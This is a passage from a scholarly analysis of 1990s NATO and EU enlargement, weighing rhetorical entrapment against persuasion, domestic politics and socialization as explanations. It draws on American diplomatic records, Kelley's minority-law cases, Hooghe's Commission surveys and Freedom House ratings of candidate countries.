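Havel told Clinton that Czechs felt they were "living in a vacuum" and wanted to join both NATO and the European Community because they shared European values. He denied that his country faced an imminent threat and called membership part of "a reshaping of our identity". He also argued that Czech success would encourage reform further east and that failure would set a bad example.

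Wałęsa spoke mostly about danger, saying "We are all afraid of Russia" and that Poland needed "the protection of U.S. muscle". He did not explicitly ask to join NATO. His foreign minister said only that Poland supported the alliance and found its existing consultation forum useful.

In public, Havel had told NATO's council in 1991 that the West bore a great responsibility toward the east, and Wałęsa would later denounce Partnership for Peace as "Yalta II", after the 1945 conference that many Poles blame for leaving them under Soviet control. But in the Oval Office neither man reminded Clinton of western promises or suggested that a refusal would be a betrayal. The closest either came was Wałęsa's complaint that Western Europe had not yet accepted Poland.

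Clinton made no promises to Havel or Wałęsa. He agreed that the Czechs should be "a critical part of Europe", but he spent much of the conversation with Havel on Bosnia, and he told Wałęsa that Russia was not too strong at present.

An appeal that nobody wrote down may have mattered most. According to Time's *How Clinton Decided on NATO Expansion*, the two presidents cornered Clinton while waiting for the speeches at the museum ceremony and urged him to admit East European states. James Goldgeier's article *The U.S. Decision to Enlarge NATO* (1999), adapted from his book *Not Whether But When*, also says that Clinton first became interested in the idea because of their appeals that month to erase the line Stalin had drawn through Europe. If so, Clinton was open to persuasion but not trapped, since he had been in office for three months, had not campaigned on NATO and had made no promise that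 they could hold him to.

### From Partnership for Peace to "when and how"

In September 1993 Clinton's national security adviser, Anthony Lake, announced that American strategy would centre on enlarging the community of market democracies. NATO was an obvious way to do that in Central Europe, and the administration also wanted to show that the United States could still lead after the Cold War. Lake became the most important early supporter of NATO enlargement.

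Most officials who worked on NATO or Russia opposed enlargement. Goldgeier explains in *Process, Politics, and Policy*, the opening chapter of his book, that the armed forces did not want to promise to defend more countries, feared losing Russia's cooperation on security and wanted to be sure that new members could contribute. The Pentagon liked Partnership for Peace because it built military ties with everyone and put off the question of new guarantees. Lake's side could accept the programme as a first step towards enlargement.

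Because the programme suited both sides, American officials could describe it in different ways. Secretary of State Warren Christopher went to Moscow on 22 October 1993 to explain it. Documents in the National Security Archive's *Russian president led to believe Partnership for Peace was alternative* show that he told Russia's foreign minister there would be "no predetermined new members" and that the programme would be "open to all". President Boris Yeltsin welcomed what he took to be an alternative to enlargement. Strobe Talbott, another senior American official, later summarized the real message as "PFP today, enlargement tomorrow".

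This complicates Schimmelfennig's starting point. He asks what turned a satisfactory partnership into membership, but some of the officials behind the partnership already expected it to lead to membership and did not need to be pressured into enlargement.

In Prague in January 1994, Clinton said that NATO's admission of new members was now only a matter of "when and how". In a Warsaw speech that July, he called on the allies to start discussing the next steps. Lake had urged him to be clear on both occasions. Yet officials had not decided the policy at any formal meeting, and according to Goldgeier, most of the bureaucracy did not notice that it had changed.

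In late September 1994 Richard Holbrooke, the new assistant secretary of state for Europe, waved pages of the two speeches at a stunned group from the Pentagon and told them it was up to them to act on the president's words. The Pentagon officials gave way because the president was their superior. They had made no promises about Central Europe themselves, and Holbrooke did not need to shame them. The episode resembles entrapment only in that Holbrooke used a public commitment to overcome people who disagreed with it.

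Defense Secretary William Perry kept trying to delay enlargement. In a passage of his memoir quoted in the blog post *NATO expansion and the US-Russian relationship*, he recalls asking Clinton for a full meeting of the National Security Council, where he argued for waiting a few years. To his surprise, Christopher and Lake said nothing, and Vice President Al Gore argued forcefully for going ahead. Perry lost because the president disagreed with him, but his experience shows that a senior American could object to the timing without being accused of abandoning western values.

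### How much the 1994 elections mattered

Goldgeier gives Lake, Holbrooke and a few allies most of the credit for the change in policy. Mary Elise Sarotte (2019), in *How to Enlarge NATO*, uses newly released files to give a somewhat different account. According to the University of Oslo's abstract for a seminar on the article, the Defense Department, the State Department and Clinton's presidential library declassified the files after she appealed.

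In Sarotte's account, officials disagreed mainly about how to enlarge. One group wanted to offer full membership quickly to a few states, while the other wanted to bring in many states slowly and in stages. Sarotte attributes the first group's victory to Russian missteps, pressure from Central and East European leaders and, "above all", the Republicans' success in the congressional elections of November 1994. The Republican platform, the Contract with America, had endorsed faster enlargement.

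The elections cannot have created the policy, because Clinton had spoken in Prague ten months before the vote and Holbrooke had confronted the Pentagon more than a month before it. But they can explain why the faster version prevailed over the phased one. *A Europe Whole and Free*, a review of Goldgeier's book, understates the role of politics when it reports that politics received little attention until after the administration had decided. The administration did not decide at a single moment, and Goldgeier himself stresses that the White House always had re-election in mind.

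Goldgeier thinks that Clinton had both strategic and electoral reasons for enlarging NATO. He rejects the critics' claim that Clinton was buying Polish-American votes, as well as officials' claim that politics was irrelevant. The officials who told him this in interviews usually added that they had of course understood the political context. He points out that enlargement never became a big issue for the public, but that no large organized group opposed it either, so Clinton could pursue it with little political risk.

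Russia opposed enlargement. On 5 December 1994, at a summit in Budapest, Yeltsin accused the United States of domineering behaviour and warned of a "cold peace". The National Security Archive (2021) attributes the outburst to domestic politics in both countries and to Clinton's attempt to enlarge NATO and befriend Russia at the same time.

By then it was harder for Clinton to back down. Goldgeier writes that Clinton could not risk undermining Yeltsin, but also could not be seen to let Moscow decide Central Europe's future. Backing down would have meant something close to a loss of credibility, partly because of Clinton's own speeches. That may explain why he did not drop the policy when it became awkward, but not why he adopted it.

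### The 1995 study and the wait for Yeltsin

The allies' *Study on NATO Enlargement*, published in September 1995, set out principles for enlargement. *NATO in the 21st Century* (1999) lists reasons from the study, including strengthening European integration on the basis of shared democratic values and improving the alliance's capacity for peacekeeping. Defense Secretary Perry, who had asked for delay, could not stop enlargement but could still help to make entry demanding, and the membership criteria became known as the "Perry Principles".

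The study did not set a date for enlargement or name the countries that NATO would admit. The lack of a date suited Clinton, who did not want to announce a timetable before Russia's presidential election in July 1996. NATO could hardly have enlarged sooner, because it was failing to manage the war in Bosnia until the Dayton peace accords of late 1995. In Detroit in October 1996, after Yeltsin's re-election and two weeks before the American election, Clinton told a large audience of Americans of Central and Eastern European descent that new members should join in 1999.

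Smith (2026), in a thesis that draws on declassified files, concludes that nobody planned the enlargement. A series of smaller steps gradually closed off the alternatives, and the administration then pushed to finish by NATO's fiftieth anniversary in 1999, setting some concerns aside. Schimmelfennig also describes small steps that become hard to reverse. But electoral promises, an approaching anniversary and fear of looking weak toward Moscow can lock in a policy as firmly as a democratic norm can, so lock-in is not necessarily evidence of rhetorical entrapment.

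### Chirac and Kohl in private

Washington was much less sure of its allies than it let on. In November 1996 Javier Solana, NATO's secretary general, warned the American ambassador that European support for enlargement was still weak and that some governments seemed ready to put Moscow first. In January 1997 Talbott, by then deputy secretary of state, visited London, Paris and Bonn to get their agreement on how to negotiate with Russia.

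Ronald Asmus reports these talks from American memoranda in *Opening NATO's Door*. He joined the State Department three months after them and helped carry out the policy, so he writes as a committed participant, but he quotes the documents at length.

On 14 January the French president, Jacques Chirac, told Talbott that imposing enlargement on Russia could bring down Yeltsin's government. He played down the need for enlargement and added, "I would never say that in public, of course". When Talbott asked whether France would go ahead if talks with Russia failed, Chirac avoided the question. He had already raised with Poland's president the idea of postponing the Madrid summit.

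Evidence of this kind is missing for most of the governments that were reluctant to enlarge the EU. Chirac admitted to an American envoy that he had concealed his doubts. He did not say whose reaction worried him, but it can hardly have been Washington's, since he was telling its envoy. That leaves the candidates, the other allies and the public, all of whom had heard western leaders praise an undivided Europe. He may have feared looking like a hypocrite, as Schimmelfennig would expect, or just wanted to stay popular in Warsaw.

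Helmut Kohl, the German chancellor, was much more supportive when Talbott reached Bonn the next day. He was "absolutely against" postponing the summit. He spoke of the moral case, but said enlargement was "not just a moral issue" and was also "in our self-interest", particularly because of Germany's relations with Poland. He also warned that many in Europe would blame the Americans if the project failed.

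Kohl had been slow to reach this position. His defence minister, Volker Rühe, had called for opening NATO as early as March 1993. Schimmelfennig's interviews at the defence ministry suggest that Rühe felt responsible toward Polish friends and also wanted to move the West's frontier away from Germany's border. The foreign minister, Klaus Kinkel, worried about isolating Russia, and for several years Kohl leaned toward Kinkel's view. Kohl's remarks to Talbott support Moravcsik and Vachudova's objection that the same lasting interest can lead a government both to preach a principle and to act on it.

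Kohl also told Talbott that many western Europeans were hypocritical about supporting Central Europe, especially in the EU. He believed that some of his colleagues publicly supported a policy they would have rejected anonymously, and he was not sure that expansion would win a majority in "a truly secret vote among my EU colleagues". This was one leader's guess, made while he was presenting Germany as the reliable partner, but he had sat in the European Council throughout the 1990s.

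### Three invitations or five

In early 1997 Solana proposed choosing among the candidates through a "late and quiet process". He would sound out governments individually, avoid formal discussion before the summit and prevent leaks to the candidates. If publicity makes selfish positions harder to defend, this procedure should have protected members from that pressure.

Romania elected a reformist president, Emil Constantinescu, in 1996, and France backed the country's bid to join NATO. Toader (2020), a study based on American embassy cables, quotes the American ambassador in Bucharest, Alfred Moses, who reported that Romania had been "on no one's NATO radar screen only a year ago" and was now at the centre of the controversy. Italy and others also backed Slovenia, the richest of the candidates.

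When foreign ministers met in Portugal in late May, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright left lunch shaken and angry at how little support she had for inviting only three countries. On 12 June Clinton announced that he would support only Czechia, Hungary and Poland. The Los Angeles Times' *Slovenia, Romania Not Invited to the NATO Expansion Ball* reported that a majority of members also backed Romania and Slovenia. The Arms Control Association counted eight states, including Canada and Germany, that eventually adopted France's position. Five members, including the United States and Britain, held out for three invitations.

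RFE/RL (1997), an American-funded broadcaster, reported that at Madrid on 8 July, Chirac and his supporters argued that all five countries already met the conditions for membership. This was rhetorical action aimed at the United States, in which Chirac asked why Washington would not apply the alliance's own standards consistently.

Washington did not give way, and the summit invited only three countries. Clinton answered the argument with "not yet". In the Public Papers of the Presidents (1997), he calls Romania and Slovenia potentially "strong candidates for future admission" and hopes for a clear message that NATO's door remains open. The allies' communiqué praised both countries and promised to review enlargement in 1999. Stanley Sloan's *NATO* (1997), a report for the US Congress, describes "hard bargaining" over the result.

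Democratic standards partly explain the exclusion of Romania, which had only recently elected a reformist government, but Slovenia's exclusion is harder to explain this way. In June Defense Secretary William Cohen told his Italian counterpart that the American decision might have been different if others had not paired Slovenia with Romania. If he meant it, the United States turned down a candidate it might have accepted because it wanted to keep another out. Clinton had told Kohl in May that new members must be able to meet their obligations, so that the alliance would be "credible" and "not purely political". That was a respectable argument, but Cohen's remark suggests that it was not the whole reason for excluding Slovenia.

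Slovenia's supporters did not apply a principle very consistently either. In December 1996 the United States asked the allies to declare that the first new members would not be the last, but could not get them to agree. Some of the governments that wanted five invitations in July must therefore have been unwilling, seven months earlier, to let NATO promise a second round. France's change was the most striking. In January Chirac privately doubted the need to enlarge, but by late February he was in Bucharest promoting Romania.

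The refusals also show how unanimity favours a government that wants a shorter list, since any of the sixteen members could in principle have kept Romania off it. The result therefore does not by itself prove American dominance.

France's decision not to retaliate is better evidence. It could have withheld its approval of the other three, and there was some concern that it would. Chirac cared less about enlargement than Clinton did, which by the logic of bargaining should have given him considerable leverage, but he settled for assurances that Romania and Slovenia would be leading candidates next time. A French veto would have excluded Poland, Hungary and Czechia, whose claim Chirac did not dispute in public, and France would probably have had to veto without Germany, because Kohl supported the summit. Both considerations may have held him back, and the American records do not show which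 mattered more.

Clinton's refusal did cause some resentment. In a private conversation with Germany's president, Roman Herzog, on 24 July, he acknowledged that some Europeans were criticizing how his government had handled enlargement and said he regretted how some of the issues had "played out". As NATO's strongest member, the United States could withstand that resentment. But Romania and Slovenia could later cite the promise of an open door, and both joined in 2004.

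### The Senate vote

On 30 April 1998 the Senate approved the enlargement by 80 votes to 19, well above the two thirds it needed. Goldgeier attributes the margin to low cost estimates, the agreement that gave Russia a voice but no veto in NATO's affairs, and an effective campaign by the administration and its supporters. Republicans also regarded the policy as their own because they had put it in the Contract with America. Many of them saw it as a hedge against Moscow, while the administration talked about uniting Europe.

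Senators had more doubts about enlargement than the final count showed. Earlier that day, an amendment to pause further enlargement after the first three countries had failed by 59 votes to 41. At least 21 senators must therefore have supported the pause and then voted for the treaty. A week later Clinton told the Italian prime minister, Romano Prodi, that the result was "a little misleading" because many who had voted yes were reluctant.

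Moral language helped to build this majority but did not silence the minority. The *New York Times* campaigned against enlargement, and George Kennan, the diplomat who had devised the policy of containing the Soviet Union, called it the "most fateful error" of American policy since the Cold War. Senators argued openly that enlargement would weaken NATO or provoke Russia. American critics could oppose the policy for other respectable reasons, such as reducing the risk of nuclear war, without rejecting democracy in Europe.

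### What private records can show

In the January 1997 memoranda, a leader says that his private view differed from his public one, an admission that speeches could rarely include. Private records can also reveal objections that governments later dropped, such as the allies' refusal to promise a second round, and which arguments were not used in private. Shaming, for example, is prominent in Havel's speeches but almost absent from the notes of his talk with Clinton.

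But people in confidential meetings are also speaking to an audience. Havel wanted something from Clinton, and may have spoken about values because he thought they would appeal to him. Kohl wanted Talbott to consider Germany more dependable than France. Notes of a conversation are evidence of what the speakers thought would persuade a particular listener, which is not always what they believed.

The records are also mostly American. They contain what Chirac told Talbott but not what he told his own advisers, so they are bound to make Washington look central. But Yevgeny Primakov, Russia's foreign minister in 1997, described Washington as central too, although he had tried to exploit the differences between the allies. He told Talbott that he preferred to deal with the Americans directly because he was not so naive as to think "that you don't call the shots", and he described the role of countries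 like France as "ornamental".

### Trapped, persuaded or following

The table sets out how much each of four influences seems to have mattered at the main turning points.

| Turning point | Moral argument | Clinton's own conviction | Domestic politics | Russia and Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals of April 1993 | Strong from Havel, weaker from Wałęsa | Interested, but made no promise | Little sign of it | Wałęsa feared Russia; Clinton wanted to help Yeltsin |
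| Prague, January 1994 | Provided the language | Strong, since no formal decision required the statement | A wish to show leadership | Partnership for Peace was meant to reassure Russia |
| Dispute with the Pentagon, late 1994 | Weak | Decisive once Holbrooke invoked it | Strong, and helped the faster plan win | Russia was a main reason for delay |
| Study of 1995 | Supplied reasons and criteria | Steady | Republicans pressed for speed | Yeltsin's election set the pace |
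| Madrid, July 1997 | Used by France to argue for five | Firm on three | The Senate still had to ratify | An agreement with Russia was in place; Kohl wanted a stable Poland |
| Senate, April 1998 | Helped supporters, did not silence critics | Assured the administration's campaign | Decisive | Many Republicans wanted a hedge against Russia |

Entrapment poorly describes how Washington came to support enlargement. Some people in the Clinton administration wanted to enlarge from early on, and the president sided with them. Persuasion and the prospect of some electoral benefit better explain Clinton's own support. His convictions are hard to measure, since Goldgeier notes that they were generally weaker on foreign policy than on domestic questions and that friends and foes alike knew him for changing positions easily. Retreat became harder after the Prague speech, so entrapment may have helped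 sustain the policy.

The allies' reasons for supporting enlargement varied. Germany's leaders came to see it as a national interest. Britain told Talbott that it was ready to proceed with or without an agreement with Russia, and gave no sign of needing to be shamed into enlargement. Other governments seem to have followed the United States, especially after their failure to manage the Bosnian war made them more willing to accept American leadership.

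France is the best candidate for entrapment, because President Chirac admitted to holding a view that he would not voice in public. But he spent the summit demanding a larger enlargement than Washington would accept, which a government trying only to escape criticism would not need to do. Once he could no longer expect to delay the first invitations, championing Romania let him gain influence in the east and challenge American leadership while appealing to NATO's own principles.

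## Interviews and field studies of socialization

The records of NATO's decision to enlarge show what leaders told one another, but rarely whether anyone had come to believe in the principles at stake. Researchers have tried to find out by interviewing and surveying officials, and by comparing how governments behaved with and without the prospect of a reward.

One socialization claim is that the candidates absorbed liberal norms after 1989 and so became hard to refuse. The other is that the existing members had absorbed those norms themselves and felt bound to admit any European democracy that asked. Either could be true without the other, since committed democrats might have applied to organizations whose members were cynical about these norms, and sincere members might have admitted governments that only pretended to share them.

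*Security Institutions as Agents of Socialization?* (Gheciu 2005) and *International Actors on the Domestic Scene* (Kelley 2004) studied the candidate countries. *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization* (Hooghe 2005) surveyed senior European Commission officials, so it covers insiders but not the governments that decide admissions.

### Three reasons to follow a norm

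Gheciu and Hooghe published their articles in a collection with a common framework. Its introduction, *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe* (Checkel 2005), distinguishes three mechanisms by which an institution can bring people to follow its norms: strategic calculation, role playing and normative suasion.

A hypothetical defence official in a country that hopes to join NATO might start publishing her ministry's budget for any of three reasons. If she is calculating, she publishes it because NATO rewards countries that do. If she is playing a role, she publishes it because defence ministries in NATO countries do, and she no longer considers the reward. If NATO's advisers have persuaded her, she publishes it because she thinks taxpayers have a right to see the figures.

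Checkel calls role playing type I socialization, in which an official learns what people expect of her and does it, whether or not she agrees. Persuasion produces type II socialization, in which she adopts the community's norms or interests as her own. Calculating rewards alone produces neither type, because her conduct would change with the rewards, but it may start the process. Krasnodębska (2014), in *Socialization as a power discourse*, explains that a state may conform at first to win membership and come to believe in the norms after years of routine contact with other members.

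In *Why Comply?*, Checkel had earlier contrasted two explanations of conformity, one based on coercion and incentives and the other on social learning. Both can produce the same outward behavior, so to tell them apart, a researcher can question the people involved or look for a situation in which nobody is offering a reward. Gheciu and Hooghe relied on questioning people. Kelley also interviewed widely, but her main evidence is a comparison of cases with and without a reward.

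### NATO as a teacher

Gheciu studied the Czech Republic and Romania. Her book on the subject, which includes the chapter *NATO’s Socialization Practices in the Post–Cold War Period*, lists interviews from 1999 and 2000. At the time, the Czech Republic had just joined NATO and Romania was still hoping to join.

Gheciu argues that NATO, usually seen as a purely military alliance, helped rebuild how these states governed themselves. In a book chapter version of the article, Gheciu (2007) listed the norms NATO promoted. At home, governments should be open about defence policy and budgets, divide authority over security between different branches of the state, and control the armed forces through civilian ministries. Abroad, they should settle disputes peacefully, work through multilateral bodies and promote democracy and human rights.

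In her account NATO relied heavily on teaching and persuasion. Teaching gave both sides a shared set of ideas about how a normal western state behaves, and NATO's representatives could then appeal to those ideas when they argued for a particular reform. Gheciu identifies three conditions that affected whether this worked:

- both sides accepted their roles, NATO as teacher and the candidates as students;
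- the students identified with the western community that NATO claimed to embody;
- the two sides met systematically.

She concludes that NATO often changed how people in these countries defined their national identity and interests, as well as how they behaved. In Checkel's terms, this is type II socialization, and it is the strongest claim about socialization in the candidate countries.

Interviews are useful for studying beliefs because an interviewer can ask why someone supported a reform, but they also let people present themselves well. A Romanian official in 1999 still wanted an invitation to join NATO and had a strong reason to sound convinced. A Czech official had less to gain by then, so Czech testimony should carry more weight. An interview in 1999 also can't show directly what the same person thought in 1993, before most of the teaching took place.

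A further difficulty is that both countries were hoping for membership during the years of teaching. The Wilson Center's *Once In The Club* attributes Czech entry to the country's general political and economic progress and to its having met NATO's criteria on civil-military relations and the ability to operate with allied forces. It adds that the Czech army concentrated on military competence to be accepted. The army could have learned a great deal that way, but it started at least partly because it wanted membership.

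Krasnodębska objects that the condition about identity is circular. If candidates accept western norms because they already see themselves as western, then socialization depends on the shared identity it is supposed to produce. The objection is fair, but it does not refute Gheciu's argument. Czech politicians could feel entirely western in 1991 and still not know what questions a parliament should ask about a defence budget, and NATO could teach them that without having created their western identity.

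### Persuasion with and without the offer of membership

Kelley examined laws on ethnic minorities in Latvia, Estonia, Slovakia and Romania from 1991 to 1999. Many candidates did not want to be taught on this subject. Latvia and Estonia had large Russian-speaking populations, many of whom had no citizenship after independence. Slovakia and Romania had Hungarian minorities, whom nationalist politicians targeted.

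The EU, the Council of Europe (a separate human rights body) and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) pressed these governments to change their laws. Sometimes they only argued, praised and criticized, and sometimes the EU or the Council of Europe also made membership depend on the change. Kelley divided the record into 64 cases, each covering one issue under one government, and interviewed 76 people, including politicians from different ethnic groups and parties. She then judged whether each resulting law met international standards.

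| What the organizations did | Cases | Law met the standards | Partly met them | Did not meet them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Persuasion and social pressure only | 25 | 2 | 5 | 18 |
| The same, with membership made conditional | 19 | 14 | 2 | 3 |

Governments adopted fully satisfactory laws in 74 percent of cases with conditionality and 8 percent of cases with persuasion alone. Where domestic opposition was strong, conditionality produced such laws in 7 of 12 attempts and persuasion alone in none of 15.

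The raw figures slightly understate the effect of persuasion, because the organizations intervened more often where opposition was high. When Kelley controlled for opposition in a statistical model, persuasion had an effect. With weak opposition, the estimated chance of a satisfactory law was 24 percent if no organization was involved and 74 percent if the organizations used persuasion alone, although the higher figure rests on five cases or fewer. With strong opposition, the chance was 3 percent with persuasion alone and 57 percent with conditionality added.

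Latvia shows the pattern within a single country. In 1994 its parliament was considering a quota that would have let only about 2,000 people a year become citizens, when some 700,000 residents had no Latvian citizenship. The Council of Europe told a Latvian delegation that the quota would rule out membership. Parliament passed the law anyway in June, the prime minister asked the president to send it back, and in July parliament removed the quota. For the next few years the organizations tried without success to persuade Latvia to fix the remaining problems. In 1998 the EU made fixing them a condition of EU membership, and Latvia again complied.

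In Estonia, the OSCE spent about six years urging the government to give citizenship to stateless children. Parliament agreed in December 1998, after the EU took up the demand. Liia Hanni, a member of the Estonian parliament, told Kelley that she changed her vote because of the link to EU membership. Other interviewees described politicians who were very polite to the OSCE's envoy but mocked his suggestions after he left.

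Romania's case suggests that shaming has limited power. When the Council of Europe invited Romania to join in 1993, it called on the government to pass a law on national minorities, in keeping with commitments the country had already made. Romania joined but did not pass the law. The Council's representatives criticized the government publicly in 1994, and the government made more promises. In January 1995, it formalized a coalition with three nationalist parties that made the law impossible to pass. With Council membership no longer at stake, the government accepted the embarrassment of breaking its public commitment. This fits Schimmelfennig's own condition that governments under strong domestic pressure are hard to shame, but it also suggests how easily that pressure can outweigh a promise.

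The organizations never used conditionality without persuasion, so Kelley had to infer what conditionality would have achieved alone. She concluded that it supplied the motive, while persuasion often shaped the content of the law. She also measured laws rather than beliefs, and notes that people may change their minds without any change in policy. Her results therefore do not rule out that NATO changed Czech officials' beliefs.

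Gheciu and Kelley may both be largely right, because they studied different kinds of norm. Civilian control of the army probably threatened fewer political careers than citizenship for Russian speakers did, and Kelley found that persuasion works best when domestic opposition is low. The disagreement with Schimmelfennig (2005) is sharper. In *Strategic Calculation and International Socialization*, he treats socialization in the region as reinforcement, which succeeds when the international and domestic benefits of compliance outweigh the drawbacks over a long period. He argues that lasting compliance in countries that had been violating liberal norms required the prospect of joining the EU and NATO.

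### Conformity followed the promise

Even if the candidates did become better democracies, for whatever reason, it still has to be shown that this made them hard to refuse, and the dates fit this claim poorly. The EU promised membership to the associated countries in June 1993. Kelley observes that conditions in her four countries in the early 1990s did not particularly favour the accommodation of minorities, and the EU drew up detailed demands for each country only from 1996 onwards. Most of the reforms she describes came after the promise, and largely because of it.

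Candidates' conduct better explains the later stages. The EU, for example, invited Slovakia to negotiate only after voters had removed Vladimír Mečiar's government, which had resisted several of its demands, including one for a law on minority languages. The new government passed that law in 1999, although the prime minister, Mikuláš Dzurinda, told his critics that it had not been his idea.

Whether Dzurinda believed in the law hardly matters for rhetorical entrapment, because a candidate that meets the standard reluctantly is as awkward to refuse as one that meets it willingly. Latvia became harder to turn away even though its prime minister, Guntars Krasts, explained in 1998 that it had complied because "there was no other way to get a positive progress report."

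Kelley's findings are more damaging to the constructivist view that outsiders earn a claim to membership by coming to share the community's values. If the outsiders complied mostly to get in, the members admitted them for sharing values that some had adopted only formally. The members may not have known or may not have minded.

### Does Brussels change its own officials?

The claim about the existing members is harder to study because the people who matter most are heads of government and their ministers. Hooghe looked for socialization in the Commission, reasoning that if an international organization can change what its staff believe, it should happen there. Commission officials must by law serve the European interest and take no instructions from governments.

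She surveyed its top civil servants in 1996 and 2002, receiving 105 replies from 204 officials in the first survey and 93 from 230 in the second. The officials were more pro-European than national elites or the public. Across thirteen policies, average support for deciding at European level was 65 percent among the officials, 56 percent among national elites and 53 percent among the public.

Working in Brussels does not seem to have made officials more supportive of a supranational Europe. Hooghe measured this support on a scale from 1 to 7 and found that each year of service was associated with a rise of only 0.014 points, too small to distinguish from zero. At that rate, she calculates, an official who arrived neutral would need 71 years to move up by one point. The best predictor was how federal the official's home country was. Other things being equal, officials from the most centralized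 countries scored about 3.8 and those from the most federal about 5.7. Officials who had spent longer in a national civil service tended to be less supportive.

The 78 officials who had joined before the age of thirty were an exception. For them, each year of service was associated with a rise of 0.077 points, or about one point every thirteen years. Hooghe takes this as evidence that organizations can shape people who arrive young and with little experience. Departures may also explain the pattern. More than half of the officials she interviewed in 1996 had left the Commission by September 2001, and if disillusioned officials left sooner, long-serving ones would look more committed even if nobody had changed their mind.

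Self-interest mattered most where officials could see how a norm would hurt them. In 1996 Hooghe asked officials whether the Commission should be free of national influence, which affected promotions because governments held informal quotas of top posts. Career interests and similar incentives explained 32 percent of the variation in answers, and socialization explained 14 percent. On broad questions about Europe's future, socialization explained more than self-interest. Governments similarly endorsed enlargement in general terms but fought over beef and steel.

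None of this shows directly whether members felt bound to admit new states. Hooghe asked about supranational government, and a supranationalist might well prefer a small, closely integrated Union to a large one, as Delors did. The national officials who negotiate in the Council's working groups are closer to the decision. Some scholars expect long contact with foreign colleagues to shift their allegiance toward Europe. *Multiple Embeddedness and Socialization in Europe* (Beyers 2005) examined that expectation and offered an institutional account instead. Hooghe reports that the officials Beyers studied took their cues mainly from their own countries.

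That weakens the idea that the EU taught western governments to feel responsible for the east, but they could have learned this in their own countries. Hooghe stresses that national and international norms need not conflict, and that upbringing and party loyalty often produce support for Europe. A German chancellor or a Spanish prime minister might have felt a duty to new democracies because of his own country's history. If so, Sedelmeier's sincere self-entrapment could occur without any socialization by the EU.

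Checkel's type I socialization suggests another explanation, which neither Sedelmeier nor Schimmelfennig emphasizes. The ambassadors who let the membership promise pass without discussion in May 1993 may have acted out of habit, knowing that a representative of a member state does not argue against a united Europe, rather than out of duty or fear of embarrassment. Such a habit would leave even less evidence in the files than shame does.

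### Hungary and Poland after accession

Once a candidate joins, it has received the largest reward for reform, so its later behavior offers a natural test of whether it had absorbed the norms. Just before the 2004 enlargement, Kelley noted that none of the governments she studied had reversed the reforms she examined. She did not treat this as proof of belief, because laws are hard to undo quickly, international monitors were still watching, and the countries had not yet joined the EU.

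Hungary and Poland are the best-known cases of democratic backsliding since then. After 2010, Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary weakened the courts and brought much of the media under the control of its allies. The Law and Justice party did similar things in Poland between 2015 and 2023. The Commission began proceedings against Poland in 2017 under Article 7 of the EU treaty, which allows the members to suspend a state's voting rights, and the European Parliament did the same against Hungary in 2018.

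These events are strong evidence against the version of the socialization argument, described by Krasnodębska, in which membership deepens socialization each year until the consequences of turning back make reversal very unlikely. Two of the most celebrated reformers of the 1990s reversed course while in daily contact with those who were supposed to be socializing them.

Backsliding is weaker evidence about what people believed in the 1990s. The politicians who dismantled the reforms were often not the ones who had made them, and people's beliefs can change. Orbán became famous in 1989 as a young liberal who called for free elections and the departure of Soviet troops. He may have been insincere then, or he may have held liberal beliefs and later lost them. Many Poles evidently kept their liberal beliefs, since voters ended Law and Justice's majority in 2023.

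A simple incentive account does not fit very well either. Estonia lost the same incentive on the same day as Hungary but did not backslide. Democratic backsliding began six years after entry in Hungary and eleven years after entry in Poland, whereas a government that had only been pretending might have stopped sooner. Schimmelfennig's version fits better because it includes the domestic costs of compliance, which differ between countries and change when a new party wins power.

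The reversals also concerned courts and the media more than the norms that Gheciu and Kelley studied. Hungarian and Polish soldiers still answer to civilian ministers. Testing Gheciu's claim properly would require interviewing the same defence officials again to find out whether they still hold the views they expressed in 1999 and 2000.

### The candidates as pupils

Krasnodębska mainly objects to casting the West as teacher and the eastern states as students. She accepts that norms and identity mattered, but argues that scholars of socialization treat these states as passive recipients and judge them by how closely they resemble the West, a standard they can never fully meet. She cites Maria Mälksoo's description of these countries as "Europeans but not quite Europeans", a status that persisted after they joined the EU and NATO.

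Many Poles, Czechs and Hungarians say instead that they freed themselves from communism, returned to a Europe to which they had always belonged, and adopted western institutions because they wanted them. Krasnodębska also argues that the West needed the East, first as an opponent to define itself against during the Cold War, and then as a place to spread democracy, which gave NATO and the EU a new purpose.

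The diplomatic record supports her on the important point that influence also ran from east to west, as when Havel lobbied Clinton and Antall held Mitterrand to his word.

Her criticism applies more to Gheciu, who makes the two roles a condition of success, than to Kelley. The governments in Kelley's cases argued, stalled and bargained over the minimum they had to do. The European institutions helped Latvia devise a system of "windows", which replaced its quota and admitted applicants in stages, but parliament still refused to exempt the elderly from language tests. Kelley thinks conditionality may have worked partly because the organizations usually left room for this kind of negotiation.

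Kelley's design could not have detected any influence the candidates had in return, because she recorded only changes in their laws. Hooghe asked how long officials had worked in Brussels and where they came from, but not whom they had dealt with. Krasnodębska relies mainly on historians and other theorists, so her article gives stronger evidence that scholars have neglected eastern influence than of how much influence there was.

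## Statistical tests of admissions and vetoes

Researchers have also compared many decisions to test whether NATO and the EU usually admitted countries that met their democratic standards, and whether members usually refrained from blocking their admission. These comparisons can't show what individual ministers were thinking, but they reduce the risk of basing a theory on a few memorable cases.

### The ten candidates of 1997

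In 1997 the Commission recommended opening talks with five of the ten eastern applicants. Schimmelfennig checked that choice against the applicants' 1996–97 ratings from Freedom House, an American organization that grades countries' political freedom from 1 (best) to 7 (worst).

| Country | Commission's advice | Political rights | Civil liberties | Democratic transition | Economic transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
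| Czechia | Invite | 1 | 2 | 1.38 | 1.88 |
| Estonia | Invite | 1 | 2 | 2.06 | 2.13 |
| Hungary | Invite | 1 | 2 | 1.44 | 1.63 |
| Poland | Invite | 1 | 2 | 1.44 | 2.00 |
| Slovenia | Invite | 1 | 2 | 1.88 | 2.38 |
| Bulgaria | Wait | 2 | 3 | 3.81 | 5.38 |
| Latvia | Wait | 2 | 2 | 2.06 | 2.50 |
| Lithuania | Wait | 1 | 2 | 2.06 | 2.50 |
| Romania | Wait | 2 | 3 | 3.88 | 4.63 |
| Slovakia | Wait | 2 | 4 | 3.81 | 3.38 |

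The five invited countries scored in the same range as the existing members. Among those members, only Greece did worse, with a 3 for civil liberties. Bulgaria, Latvia, Romania and Slovakia fell short on political rights, and Freedom House had just downgraded Slovakia from "free" to "partly free".

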